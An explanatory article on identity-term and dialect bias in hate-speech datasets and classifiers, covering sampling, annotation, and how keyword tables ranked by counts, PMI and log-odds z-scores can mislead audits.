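# Keyword counts as an audit of identity-term bias in hate-speech classifiers

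## How hate-speech datasets and classifiers are made

A hate-speech classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a label or a score for how hateful it is. Social media companies run classifiers on posts and comments, either to remove material automatically or to choose what human moderators should look at. Researchers also build them, nearly always by having people label thousands of comments by hand and then fitting a machine-learning model to those labels. Some classifiers instead predict toxicity, a broader label for rude or disrespectful language likely to make people leave a discussion.

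Hate-speech classifiers have a well-known fault called identity-term bias, which means that their errors differ according to which identity term a text contains. An identity term is a word that names a social group and is not in itself an insult, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman". In 2018 Dixon and colleagues reported that a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". A simple way to look for the problem is to list the most frequent words under each label in the training data and see whether group names rank high among the comments labeled hateful. What a high rank means depends on how the words ended up under that label.

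### From a text to a decision

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, gave pairs of phrases to Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Alphabet's Jigsaw. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, scored 95%. The effect of a score depends on the threshold a site sets. A site that hides everything above 80% would hide the second sentence and keep the first.

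A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a hateful text that it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging a text reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) point out in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that both errors can harm the same people, since a classifier can penalize members of a targeted group for their own speech while missing abuse directed at them.

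How many of a classifier's flags are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all texts that carry a given label. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022 and found that 0.7% were hateful on average across eight languages and four countries. At that rate, 100,000 posts would include 700 hateful ones. A classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 630 posts that are hateful and 4,965 that are not.

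Training works by adjustment. In the simplest common design, which Davidson and colleagues used, the program turns each tweet into a list of the words and short phrases in it, weighted by how rare they are, and computes

score = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Each x stands for one word or phrase, each w is that word's weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the human labels as closely as possible. The procedure does not distinguish a word that makes a comment hateful from a word that merely appears in hateful comments. If "Muslim" occurs mostly in texts labelled as hate, a positive weight on "Muslim" improves the match. Neural networks replace the word list with a representation of the whole sentence, but they are trained to match the same labels and can learn the same shortcut.

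### What the labels record

A hate label records whether a text is hateful, while a bias label records which kind of prejudice it expresses, such as gender, religion or race. Dataset builders combine the two in various ways. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets and found 34 with a plain yes-or-no label and 54 with a hierarchy, 43 of which began with a yes-or-no question and then branched. The much-used Twitter dataset that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy released in 2016 has the labels racism, sexism and neither, so a single label records both whether a tweet is hateful and which kind of prejudice it expresses.

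The order in which annotators answer questions affects how a word count can be interpreted. The *HateDay* annotators first sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, and named a target group only for the hateful ones. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, has a similar list of targets, including disability, ethnicity, gender, politics and religion. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reversed the order for 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Their annotators first decided whether a comment referred to gender, and only then whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. A list of the top words under "gender" therefore describes hateful posts in *HateDay*, but in *GENDIS* it would also cover neutral comments such as "the woman in blue is the host", an example from the guidelines.

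### Sampling

Hate speech is so rare that most of the labelling effort in a random sample goes to posts that aren't hateful. At a rate of 0.7%, 20,000 random tweets contain about 140 hateful ones, and three people had to read all 20,000. Most dataset builders therefore search for likely material before labelling. Of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 73 used keywords, 26 collected comments addressed to particular pages or accounts, and 25 collected the output of particular users, with many datasets mixing methods. The keywords are sometimes the names of groups. In *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020) give examples of the search terms behind several corpora, including "migrant" in a French list and a word they translate as "woman" in an Arabic one.

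*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examines how searching for posts affects a dataset by comparing six frequently cited collections. None was a purely random sample. Three began with random posts and added material to raise the share of abuse, and in the other three the builders had more or less picked the topics. The paper ranks the words in two Twitter datasets by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the abuse label, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the label is when a word is present than it is overall. In the nearly random dataset, the top ten words were all slurs, insults or profanity. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". The search had pulled in a long argument about whether women should commentate on football, and because the sexist tweets in it were labelled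 as abuse, words about the topic became associated with that label.

Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on that dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets by hand, they judged at most 5% of the 500 to be abusive. The football words had helped the classifier within the original dataset, where deleting 25 such topic words, only about 0.2% of the vocabulary, lowered its F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and false negatives) from 80.5 to 74.7.

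The same problem affects group names. In one of the datasets with chosen topics, 14% of all posts were abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 posts that mentioned the word "Jew" were. In another, common Arabic first names were associated with abuse. A few people can also skew word counts. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a list of characteristic words under "racism" would mostly reflect one person's vocabulary.

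The six datasets differ in platform and period as well as in sampling, which weakens the comparison between them. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up that applied the different sampling methods to one body of text. Its results broadly matched those of Wiegand and colleagues, but it found that the source of the text mattered more than the sampling method.

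*GENDIS* offers a cleaner measurement because the same annotators, under the same guidelines, labelled random and keyword-drawn comments from the same channels. For each country, Koch and colleagues took 1,500 comments at random, 1,500 through a keyword list, and 200 that matched no keyword. Among the random comments about gender on which annotators agreed, 18% were negative, 67% neutral and 16% positive. In the whole set, 1,868 of 4,064 were negative, or 46%. Without the random comments, the negative share is about 58%, and nearly all of the remaining comments must come from the keyword search. The keyword lists included pronouns and supportive phrases as well as slurs, but the researchers extended them by asking a language model for terms related to gender-based violence and gendered hate speech, so the search favoured negative comments about gender.

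### Annotation

Several people usually label each comment, and the dataset's builders merge their answers. Wang and colleagues found that the builders of 48 of the 135 datasets settled disagreements by simple majority, and that 78 datasets came with no information about who the annotators were. If annotators read a way of speaking as hostile when its speakers do not, its words become overrepresented in comments labeled as hate, even if the comments were sampled fairly.

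The best evidence for this comes from work on dialect. Sap and colleagues took two widely used Twitter datasets and estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English, using a language model that other researchers had fitted to 60 million tweets and US census data. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" in one dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35). These correlations don't show whether the labels were wrong, so Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on annotators. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets from separate groups of online workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the likely race of its author, which the researchers inferred from the dialect.

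When workers were given no information about dialect or race, 42.5% of their answers for tweets in African American English were that the tweet could be offensive to someone. The share was 33.1% when workers were shown the tweet's dialect and 30.1% when they were shown the author's likely race. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only showing the author's likely race made a significant difference, lowering the share of "yes" answers from 26.9% to 18.0%.

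The labels changed between conditions even though the tweets were identical. It is less clear how far annotators were correcting themselves. The extra instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them, which nearly gave them the answer. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the paper mentions that people may adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 follow-up by Sap and others in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

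The closest evidence about identity terms is indirect and comes from *GENDIS*. In 362 comments, annotators agreed that gender was present but disagreed about how the comment used it. Of these comments, 306 were from Nigeria. One annotator read "big boy" and "man must hustle" as descriptions, while another read them as stereotypes. The annotators saw only the comment, not the video or the thread. If a dataset builder has to label such comments as either hateful or harmless, the counts for "boy" and "man" will include the annotators' guesses.

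### Actual usage

A skewed count of identity terms can also come from correct labels. Google gives Perspective as an example on its developer site. The model did well on test data, and the Jigsaw team then audited the human raters' labels as a precaution, but users still ran into false positives on comments with identity terms. A second audit found that most training comments containing terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic, and that these labels were correct. The training set had too few harmless comments with those words for the model to learn that the words were neutral, so relabelling would not have helped.

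Google goes further and states that most online comments containing these terms are toxic, but it gives no counts. *GENDIS* is a reason to doubt this as a general claim, because more than four in five comments about gender in its random sample were neutral or positive. The comparison is imperfect, since *GENDIS* counts any reference to gender, including pronouns, and covers YouTube channels in three countries. Still, the audit supports Google's claim only for comments in the training set, not for online comments in general.

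*HateDay*, which did not use keyword search, gives better evidence that real hatred clusters on particular groups in particular places. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of all hate in its Indian sample, and political hate made up 66% in its German sample. A representative sample of Indian Twitter would therefore have many mentions of Muslims among its hateful posts. But a classifier's weight on "Muslim" should follow the share of posts about religion that are hateful, and the 41% figure measures only the share of hateful posts that are about religion. Because hate made up 1.7% of Indian posts, the share of religious posts that are hateful could be small even though much of the hate is about religion.

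If 80% of the comments containing a given word are labelled as hate, the figure alone doesn't show why. The dataset's builders may have searched for abuse, the annotators may have misread the speakers, or people on that site may mostly use the word in abuse. More than one of these may be true, and each calls for a different remedy. With African American English, for example, search and annotation may both have played a part. Davidson and colleagues note that the dialect is over-represented in one of the datasets that Sap and colleagues studied, because some of the search terms were common in that community's speech. Annotators who may not have known the dialect then labelled its speakers' tweets.

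### Cues that are on no list

A keyword search for identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" and "woman" misses dialect, which classifiers pick up from spelling, grammar and ordinary vocabulary. For example, the search would not flag "I saw his ass yesterday".

Sap and colleagues trained a neural classifier on each of two datasets and counted false positives by dialect. The first classifier labeled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second classifier's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first classifier was still more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), so a builder who compared only accuracy would have concluded that it served Black users better.

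Davidson and colleagues trained one classifier on each of five datasets and ran all five on tweets by two sets of users, chosen because their language was consistently close to that of either Black or white Americans. The first set had written 1.1 million tweets and the second 14.5 million. Nearly every classifier put the black-aligned tweets into its negative categories more often. One flagged 17.3% of them as offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. Another flagged 17.8% of the black-aligned tweets as abusive, against 8.0% of the white-aligned ones. The only clear exception was the racism label of the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data, which was applied more often to the white-aligned tweets, but to less than half a percent of either set.

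The two sets of users may differ in how often they swear, so the study repeated the comparison on tweets that all contained the same word. With a spelling of the n-word that is common and usually friendly among African Americans, most gaps narrowed, and two reversed for the hate label. The classifier with the largest gaps in the first test now labelled 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. For the classifier trained on the largest of the five datasets, the figures were 91.2% and 93.0%. The first classifier still labelled a larger share of the black-aligned tweets "offensive", and the second still labelled a larger share of them "abusive". When the shared word was a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate. Something other than the shared word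 was raising the scores, but the study did not look inside the classifiers to identify it. The tweets also had no human labels, so the figures are rates of flagging, and how much of the flagging was mistaken can only be inferred.

Sap and colleagues tested whether any single word explained the correlation between dialect and label. For each term in the vocabulary, they removed all tweets containing it and recomputed the correlation. Almost every correlation persisted. The exception was the "hateful" label in one dataset, where removing tweets with the friendly spelling of the n-word cut the correlation from 0.14 to 0.05. For the other labels, the link to dialect was spread over so many words that no single entry in a keyword table would reveal it.

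These results come from small models from before 2020, but dialect still matters in newer ones. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) compared how language models associate stereotyped traits with tweets of equivalent meaning in standard and African American English. The models showed bias even when the dialect was not named, and more when it was, whereas Sap's human annotators showed less bias when the dialect was named. The task was judging traits, and hate detection may behave differently. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on moderation in eleven languages, including two current guard models (language models trained to judge whether a text breaks a safety policy). In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that resemble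 them.

### Data, rule and behaviour

An auditor of a classifier may examine its training data, the rule the model learned from that data, or what the model does to people's posts once deployed. A finding about one of these is at best indirect evidence about the others.

Counting suits the data, which are labelled texts. For example, anyone with access to one dataset can check that almost 80% of its posts mentioning "Jew" are abusive. The classifier's rule is the function that turns a new text into a score. If a model adds up word weights, an auditor can read the rule directly, as Sap and colleagues did for two simple models. They found that "charlie", "bird" and "yankees" had negative weights, which pushed a tweet towards harmless. This would be hard to guess without knowing that the builders had searched for tweets using a lexicon of hate terms that included all three words, despite their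 innocent main meanings. A neural network has no such list of weights to read. Many models also start from word representations that others trained on different text, which can bring in associations absent from the labelled comments. Davidson and colleagues left these representations out of their classifiers for that reason.

A classifier's behaviour depends on the rule, the threshold and the posts it is applied to. Tonneau and colleagues scored publicly available classifiers by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks hateful posts above the rest and is 100% for a perfect ranking. The same kinds of model averaged 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on a random day of Twitter. Jigsaw's team checked both its test scores and its labels before release, but users found the false positives by typing in their own comments.

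## Keyword tables by label: how they are built and what they check

A keyword table lists the most frequent or most characteristic words under each label of a dataset. Dataset builders often include one in the paper that announces the data, with five to fifteen words per label, and readers use it to get a sense of the comments without reading them. Making one takes a few lines of code, but the choices involved affect whether "woman" or "Muslim" appears near the top.

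### From comments to counts

A program splits each comment into lowercase words, removes stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"), counts how often each remaining word occurs under each label, and sorts the words. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) follows these steps to compare categories of posts, and also excludes words that occur fewer than ten times.

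Stopword lists usually include pronouns, which can be informative when the subject is gender. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared how Democrats and Republicans talked about abortion in the US Senate, and pointed out that a stopword list would delete "her", a word with obvious political content in that debate. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, list the ten most characteristic words of hate against marginalised groups, and two of them are "she" and "her", which a standard stopword list would also have removed.

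A minimum count removes the oddest entries, such as a misspelling that occurs once. But Monroe and colleagues argue that it doesn't solve the underlying problem, because words that only just pass the minimum then tend to fill the top of the list.

The program can count every occurrence of a word, or it can count the comments that contain it. A comment that repeats an insult twelve times adds twelve to the first count and one to the second. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), a study of words ChatGPT favours, counts documents for this reason. Neither count corrects for one person writing a large share of the comments, as happened with the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data.

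### Four rankings of one small corpus

The ranking step changes the table most. Take an invented dataset of 1,000 comments, each ten words long, in which no comment repeats a word. Annotators have labelled 100 of the comments hateful, so the hateful comments hold 1,000 words and the others 9,000. Four of the words are distributed like this:

| Word | Uses in hateful comments | Uses in other comments | Skew (per 1,000 words) | PMI | Log-odds z-score |
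|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 30 | 240 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| woman | 20 | 60 | 12.0 | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| scum | 12 | 6 | 10.2 | 2.74 | 4.9 |
| ferry | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.32 | 1.7 |

The order by raw count under the hateful label is "people", "woman", "scum", "ferry". Words that are common everywhere rank high by raw count, and "people" is barely more common in the hateful comments than in the rest.

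Relative frequency divides the count by the number of words under the label:

f(w, L) = x(w, L) / n(L)

Here x(w, L) is the number of times word w occurs under label L, and n(L) is the number of words under that label. Within one label this leaves the order unchanged, since every count has the same divisor. It becomes useful when the auditor subtracts the word's relative frequency in the whole dataset, which gives the skew:

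skew(w, L) = x(w, L) / n(L) − x(w) / n

For "woman" that is 20/1,000 − 80/10,000, or 12 extra uses per 1,000 words. By skew, "woman" comes first and "scum" second.

PMI compares the label's share among comments with the word to its base rate:

PMI(w, L) = log₂ [ P(L | w) / P(L) ]

Only two comments mention "ferry", and both are hateful, so P(L | w) is 1 against a base rate of 0.1, and the PMI is log₂ 10, or 3.32. That puts "ferry" at the top of the table, followed by "scum", and "woman" drops to third.

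The log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior deals with the ferry problem. The method compares the odds of a word under the label with its odds in the rest of the data (R), after adding some imaginary text to both sides:

δ = ln [ (x(w, L) + α) / (n(L) + α₀ − x(w, L) − α) ] − ln [ (x(w, R) + α) / (n(R) + α₀ − x(w, R) − α) ]

The imaginary text is the prior. It has α₀ words in total, and α of them are the word w, usually in proportion to how common w is in a large background collection. Adding it pulls rare words towards the average and prevents division by zero when a word never occurs on one side. The last step divides δ by its estimated standard error:

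z = δ / √( 1/(x(w, L) + α) + 1/(x(w, R) + α) )

With a 1,000-word prior that has the same mix of words as the whole invented dataset, α is 1.8 for "scum" and 0.2 for "ferry". For "scum", δ is 2.19 and the standard error is 0.45, so z is 4.9. For "ferry", δ is larger, at 4.01, but the estimate is based on two uses, so the standard error is 2.34 and z is only 1.7. The order is now "scum", "woman", "ferry", "people".

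The four measures rank words from the same comments in four different orders. "Woman" comes first, second or third depending on the measure, so an auditor checking whether group names rank high could report any of these ranks. Of the 80 comments that contain "woman", 60 are harmless.

Monroe and colleagues ran the same sort of comparison on the Senate's abortion speeches of 1999 and 2000. Raw counts made "the", "of" and "and" look like Republican words because Republicans had spoken more. Differences in relative frequency still favoured common words, such as "to" and "my" on the Democratic list. Plain log-odds favoured obscure words such as "bankruptcy", which was on the Democratic list partly because a Democratic senator wanted to stop clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to escape fines. Z-scores produced lists closer to the actual debate, with the baby and the procedure on the Republican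 side and women and their right to choose on the Democratic side. Adding a prior based on Senate speech across many topics removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the Republican top twenty and brought in words such as "alive", "infant" and "brutal".

The method has since been used outside politics. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016) uses it to compare male and female streamers, on the grounds that it often detects differences in frequent words without exaggerating chance variation in rare ones, as PMI can. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of explanations for the behaviour of automated vehicles, uses it to compare each driving situation with all the others combined. This version suits a dataset with several bias labels, because each label can be compared with the rest.

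Even with better statistics, keyword tables and classifiers serve different purposes. Monroe and colleagues wanted to know which words a given group uses. They decided against training a classifier to find partisan words because a senator's party influences the choice of words, not the other way round. A hate-speech classifier predicts the label from the words, and it weighs all the words in a comment together. A word can be highly typical of hateful comments and still add little to the prediction when there is an insult next to it.

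### A Korean table with no comparison column

*K-MHaS* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 109,692 comments on Korean online news, collected between January 2018 and June 2020. Annotators decided whether each comment was hate speech, then gave each hateful comment one to four of eight labels. The dataset paper lists the five most frequent words under each label with their counts. The table below gives the top word for each label and the number of comments with that label.

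| Label | Comments with the label | Most frequent word | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11,892 | "catastrophe", a pun on a president's name | 1,427 |
| Origin | 10,197 | a slur for Chinese people | 615 |
| Physical | 8,807 | "face" | 962 |
| Age | 7,370 | a clipped form of "denture", used against the elderly | 1,918 |
| Gender | 8,044 | "woman" | 1,704 |
| Religion | 2,375 | a slur for Christians | 526 |
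| Race | 323 | "Black person" | 44 |
| Profanity | 16,304 | a common insult | 1,103 |
| Not hate speech | 59,615 | not listed | not listed |

Under "gender", the two most frequent words are ordinary identity terms, "woman" and then "man" with 990 uses. A derogatory term for mothers comes fourth with 138. Lee and colleagues had told their annotators that using the word "women" does not make a comment hate speech, and that the gender label applies only if the comment criticises or attacks women as a group. People who attack women usually mention women, so "woman" would lead the list even if every label were correct. Its high count therefore doesn't mean that the annotators ignored the instruction.

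The table has no column for harmless comments, so it doesn't show whether "woman" is more common in gender hate than in harmless comments. The word occurs 1,704 times under "gender", or about 21 times per 100 comments with that label. If the 59,615 harmless comments use it at the same rate, they contain it about 12,600 times, and its presence doesn't indicate whether a comment is hateful. If they contain it only 600 times, 74% of the uses in these two groups of comments are in gender hate, and the word would be useful evidence of hate for a classifier trained on the data.

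Overlapping labels further complicate the keyword tables. The label totals count each of the 13,607 comments with two or more labels under every label it has, for a combined 28,842 entries. "Woman" is also the third most frequent word under "physical", with 294 uses. If the word counts follow the same rule as the label totals, a comment that insults a woman's looks adds to both columns. Annotators also marked any comment with swearing as "profanity", whatever else it contained, so the profanity column shares many of its comments with the others.

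The annotation process may have shaped the table too. In a preliminary round, Lee and colleagues gave the five annotators sample keywords for each label and asked them to consider those keywords, or alternatives, in their social and historical context. The published words differ from some of the samples. Still, if annotators look for certain words when choosing a label, those words will appear under it.

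### What dataset builders conclude from their tables

Some builders treat a keyword table as evidence that their labels are good. de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, labelled sentences from Stormfront, a large white nationalist site. After cleaning, they had 1,119 hateful sentences and 8,537 others. They gave each word a hate score:

HS(w) = PMI(w, hate) − PMI(w, no hate)

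The two base rates cancel, so the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's frequency in hateful sentences and its frequency in the rest. "Ape" scored highest, at 6.81, followed by "scum". The lowest scores went to words such as "group", "week" and "thread". De Gibert and colleagues concluded that the two labels have distinguishable vocabularies, and they took this to suggest that the annotation and guidelines are sound.

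Distinct vocabularies for each label don't show that the annotators were careful. Careless annotators who marked a sentence as hateful whenever they saw certain words would produce them too. So can a skewed search, as happened with the football words in the Waseem and Hovy data. "Homosexuals" (5.31) and "homosexual" (5.05) are both in the Stormfront top fifteen, along with "filthy", "savages" and "beasts". On a white supremacist forum, the annotators may well have been right about nearly every sentence with those words, but we can't confirm that from the scores.

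The counts behind the list are also probably small. Seven of the fifteen words have the same score, 5.05. Words tie when they have the same ratio of hateful to harmless uses, such as five to one, and so many ties are unlikely with large counts. This is the "ferry" problem in real data. One more harmless sentence about homosexuals could have moved the word far down the list.

The two-word phrases are stranger, since the least hateful included "white power", "white nationalism" and "pro white". This follows from De Gibert and colleagues' definition of hate speech as a deliberate attack on a group because of its identity, as forum members use these slogans to describe their own politics. But a classifier trained on these sentences and run on ordinary social media might treat "white power" as a sign that a post is not hateful. The agreement between the three annotators is better evidence that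 the labels are consistent. It was moderate to substantial, with a kappa of about 0.61 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Yoder and colleagues instead used word lists to find out how hate against one group differs from hate against another. They combined comments from four English datasets that record which group a comment attacks, and ran SAGE, a statistical model that finds words unusually frequent in one part of a collection compared with the whole. Names for the groups, many of them derogatory, made up most of the results. The results also included references to particular histories and stereotypes, such as "oven" and "gas" in hate against Jews, "terrorist" and "bomb" in hate against Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" in hate against LGBTQ+ people.

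This design compares target groups with one another. "Jewish" leads its list because comments about Jews mention Jews, whether or not they are hateful. The lists are good evidence that hate takes a different form for each group, but they can't show whether a classifier would misread "Jewish" in a harmless comment.

Yoder and colleagues found evidence that the differences matter by training a small neural language model on comments targeting one group at a time and testing it on the others. The F1 score on hateful comments often fell from over 70 to under 40. The model trained on hate against Jews scored 79.9 on new examples of the same kind and 21.2 on hate against Black people. Vocabulary is a plausible reason for the drop, but the researchers didn't retrain the models without the group names, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from those names.

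*Ben-Misandry* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) presents 5,000 Bengali comments for detecting hatred of men. Such comments are rare online and hard to collect ethically, so the team had GPT-4.1 write all of them, in six nearly equal classes. Five are hostile, and the sixth is a control class of neutral or pro-equality comments. The team then computed the log-odds of each word in one class against the other five. They called this a construct-validity check, a test of whether the data capture the concept they are meant to capture. The words matched the intended meanings. "Custody" scored +10.63 in the class for female-supremacist talk and for derailing discussions of men's problems, and "in jail" scored +10.49 in the class for threats and violence.

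The paper gives no formula or prior for these values, which makes them hard to interpret. If they are natural logarithms of odds ratios, 10.63 would mean that the odds of "custody" are about 41,000 times as high in one class as in the others, in a corpus of only 50,425 words. A ratio that large could hardly arise unless the word never occurred in the other classes and the program replaced the zero with a tiny number. The values may instead be z-scores, which measure confidence and depend heavily on the amount of text.

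Nipu and colleagues also trained a classifier that reached 96.6% accuracy on held-out comments, and used Shapley values, a form of word attribution, to see which words drove its decisions. The model assigned one comment to the custody class with 98.9% confidence. "Custody", which was also the top word in the counts, contributed most to that decision, followed by "men".

This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be because, as the team warns, both come from the same synthetic text. GPT-4.1 may rely on a narrow set of ideas for each category. In that case, "custody" would reflect how the model writes about the subject, and both methods would find the same artefact. The researchers describe the 96.6% as reliable evidence only that the classifier can separate six GPT-4.1 writing styles. Four reviewers checked 500 comments and confirmed the large majority of the labels,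 but only one person read each comment, and all 500 were synthetic.

One of the team's checks is a good model for other datasets. They counted words for men in all six classes, including the control class. Each hostile class of about 833 comments had between 871 and 992 uses, and the harmless comments also mention men often, so the data give a classifier little reason to learn "men" as a sign of hate. Lee and colleagues could have shown whether the same was true of "woman" in their data by adding one column.

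### What the tables catch

Keyword tables take little effort to make and are good at exposing sampling accidents. Wiegand and colleagues recommend listing the words most strongly associated with each label when no second dataset is available to test on. In a dataset with many antisemitic posts, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words because of the old claim that Jews control the American media. The Waseem and Hovy tweets still contained traces of the search terms used to collect them. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. Deleting all 17 search terms lowered the classifier's F1 by about four points, so the search terms had been raising its score.

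When a list contains only a few such words, the suggested repair is to add randomly chosen posts that contain them, since most of those posts will be harmless. Wiegand and colleagues caution that this would not fully fix the Waseem and Hovy data, because their own search for topic words covered only the top 100 entries, an arbitrary cut-off.

Keyword tables also show which categories have very few examples. Under "race", the most frequent word in K-MHaS occurs 44 times and the fifth 13 times. Only 323 of the 109,692 comments have the label, so a classifier has little to learn it from, and a good overall score would hide a failure on it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the category is small because South Korea has little racial variety. But the "origin" label seems to cover much of what an English-language dataset would label as racism, together with hostility between Korean regions. Its top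 five keywords include a slur for Chinese people (615 uses), the name of the Jeolla region of South Korea (596) and "China" (539). Someone who wanted Korean examples of ethnic hatred and picked the "race" label would get the wrong comments, and the keyword table is a quick way to find that out.

The tables also show unexpected topics. The second most frequent word under "religion" is "Shincheonji", the name of a single church, with 460 uses, so the label partly reflects what people were saying about that church between 2018 and 2020. In the lists from Yoder and colleagues, "redneck" and "trash" are top terms in hate against white people, and "Catholic" is one in hate against Christians. Much of the hate against these groups, which have more social power, seems to be aimed at poorer or historically excluded people within them, which a label such as "white" conceals.

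### Where the tables mislead

New work still often omits the comparison class. In *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) trained classifiers on 1,226,202 comments merged from 36 datasets, of which 20.64% are hateful. They display the vocabulary as word clouds and report that hateful comments often contain several profanities and slurs, as well as "black". They don't report how often "black" occurs in the other 973,057 comments, where it would probably also be frequent because it is a common adjective as well as an identity term.

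Splitting text into words is harder in languages such as Korean and Bengali, which attach endings and prefixes to words. Korean writers also form insults by joining a neutral word to a short syllable. Lee and colleagues describe "dog" as a common prefix and "insect" as a common suffix in such compounds. "Insect" is counted 112 times as a separate word under "age", while the fourth entry under "gender" is a compound of "mom" and the syllable for "insect". Whether the program counts an insult as one word or two affects both columns. If it splits a compound, a neutral piece such as "mom" can rank higher because of an insult that the table no longer shows.

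Spelling variants and near-synonyms split the count for one idea among several words. The Korean gender list has two words for "woman", with 1,704 and 134 uses, and the second could easily have missed the top five. In the Stormfront list, "ape" and "apes" take two of the fifteen places, as do "homosexual" and "homosexuals". "Transgender", "transgendered" and "transgenders" take three of the ten places for LGBTQ+ people in the lists from Yoder and colleagues. Merging the forms would make room for other words but lose information, because some forms are more often hostile than others. The problem is worst for deliberate misspellings, which people use to get past filters, because each spelling may occur too few times to meet a minimum count.

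The hardest problem is that a count doesn't record how people use a word. Part of the problem is that some words have more than one meaning. De Gibert and colleagues matched their hateful vocabulary against Hatebase, an online list of hate terms, and found that 36% of the matches were in the gender category. Their examples for that category include "bird", British slang for a woman, and matching by spelling doesn't distinguish that use from the animal.

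Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, applied the same counting to Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train language models and that has no hate labels. Using sentences that mention a group, they calculated how much more often each word occurs beside that group's name than beside the names of comparable groups. They first trained a small model to remove sentences in which the group's name didn't refer to people, such as those about "Asian cuisine" or a "blind date".

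For "white", the top word was "supremacist". Udagawa and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the frequency alone whether writers use the word in a negative or offensive way. A news report on a court case, a history of segregation and an attack on white people in general would each add one to the count. The words beside "Arab" were even less informative, since most were names such as "Palestinian", "Syrian" and "Lebanon".

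To fix this, they gave each sentence a second label, called regard, which records whether the sentence is positive, negative or neutral towards the group. A word then ranks high only if it is frequent beside the group's name and tends to occur with one kind of regard. "Supremacist" and "racists" moved to the negative list for "white", and the list for "Arab" split into positive words such as "generosity" and "hospitality" and negative words such as "terrorist". A sentence saying that not every white person is racist counted as neutral, although it contains both "white" and "racist".

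That improves on counting, but the regard label introduces new errors. The researchers trained their regard model on another language model's judgements, which they acknowledge may be biased. The negative list for "Black" includes "cops", "shot", "fatally", "misconduct" and "breathe". These look like words from reports about police killings of Black people, so some of the sentences labelled negative towards the group probably describe harm done to it.

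## When a word's link to a label is spurious

A keyword table can show that "woman" is more common in hateful comments than in others. Whether that is a fault in the data depends on how strongly the word should be linked to the label. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make a text hateful. It is hard to say whether group names are spurious cues, as with "woman" in the Korean comments.

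### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. Their example is the word "amazing" in a film review. Most reviews with the word are positive, but a competent reader doesn't decide on that word alone, because the writer may have negated it or meant it sarcastically. They call a task a competency problem if, for two labels and every word x,

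P(y = 1 | x) = 0.5

Under this definition, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and praise. Gardner and colleagues accept that this correlation is useful if the aim is only to sort reviews, but they object to it when the aim is to build or test a system that understands how people express opinions.

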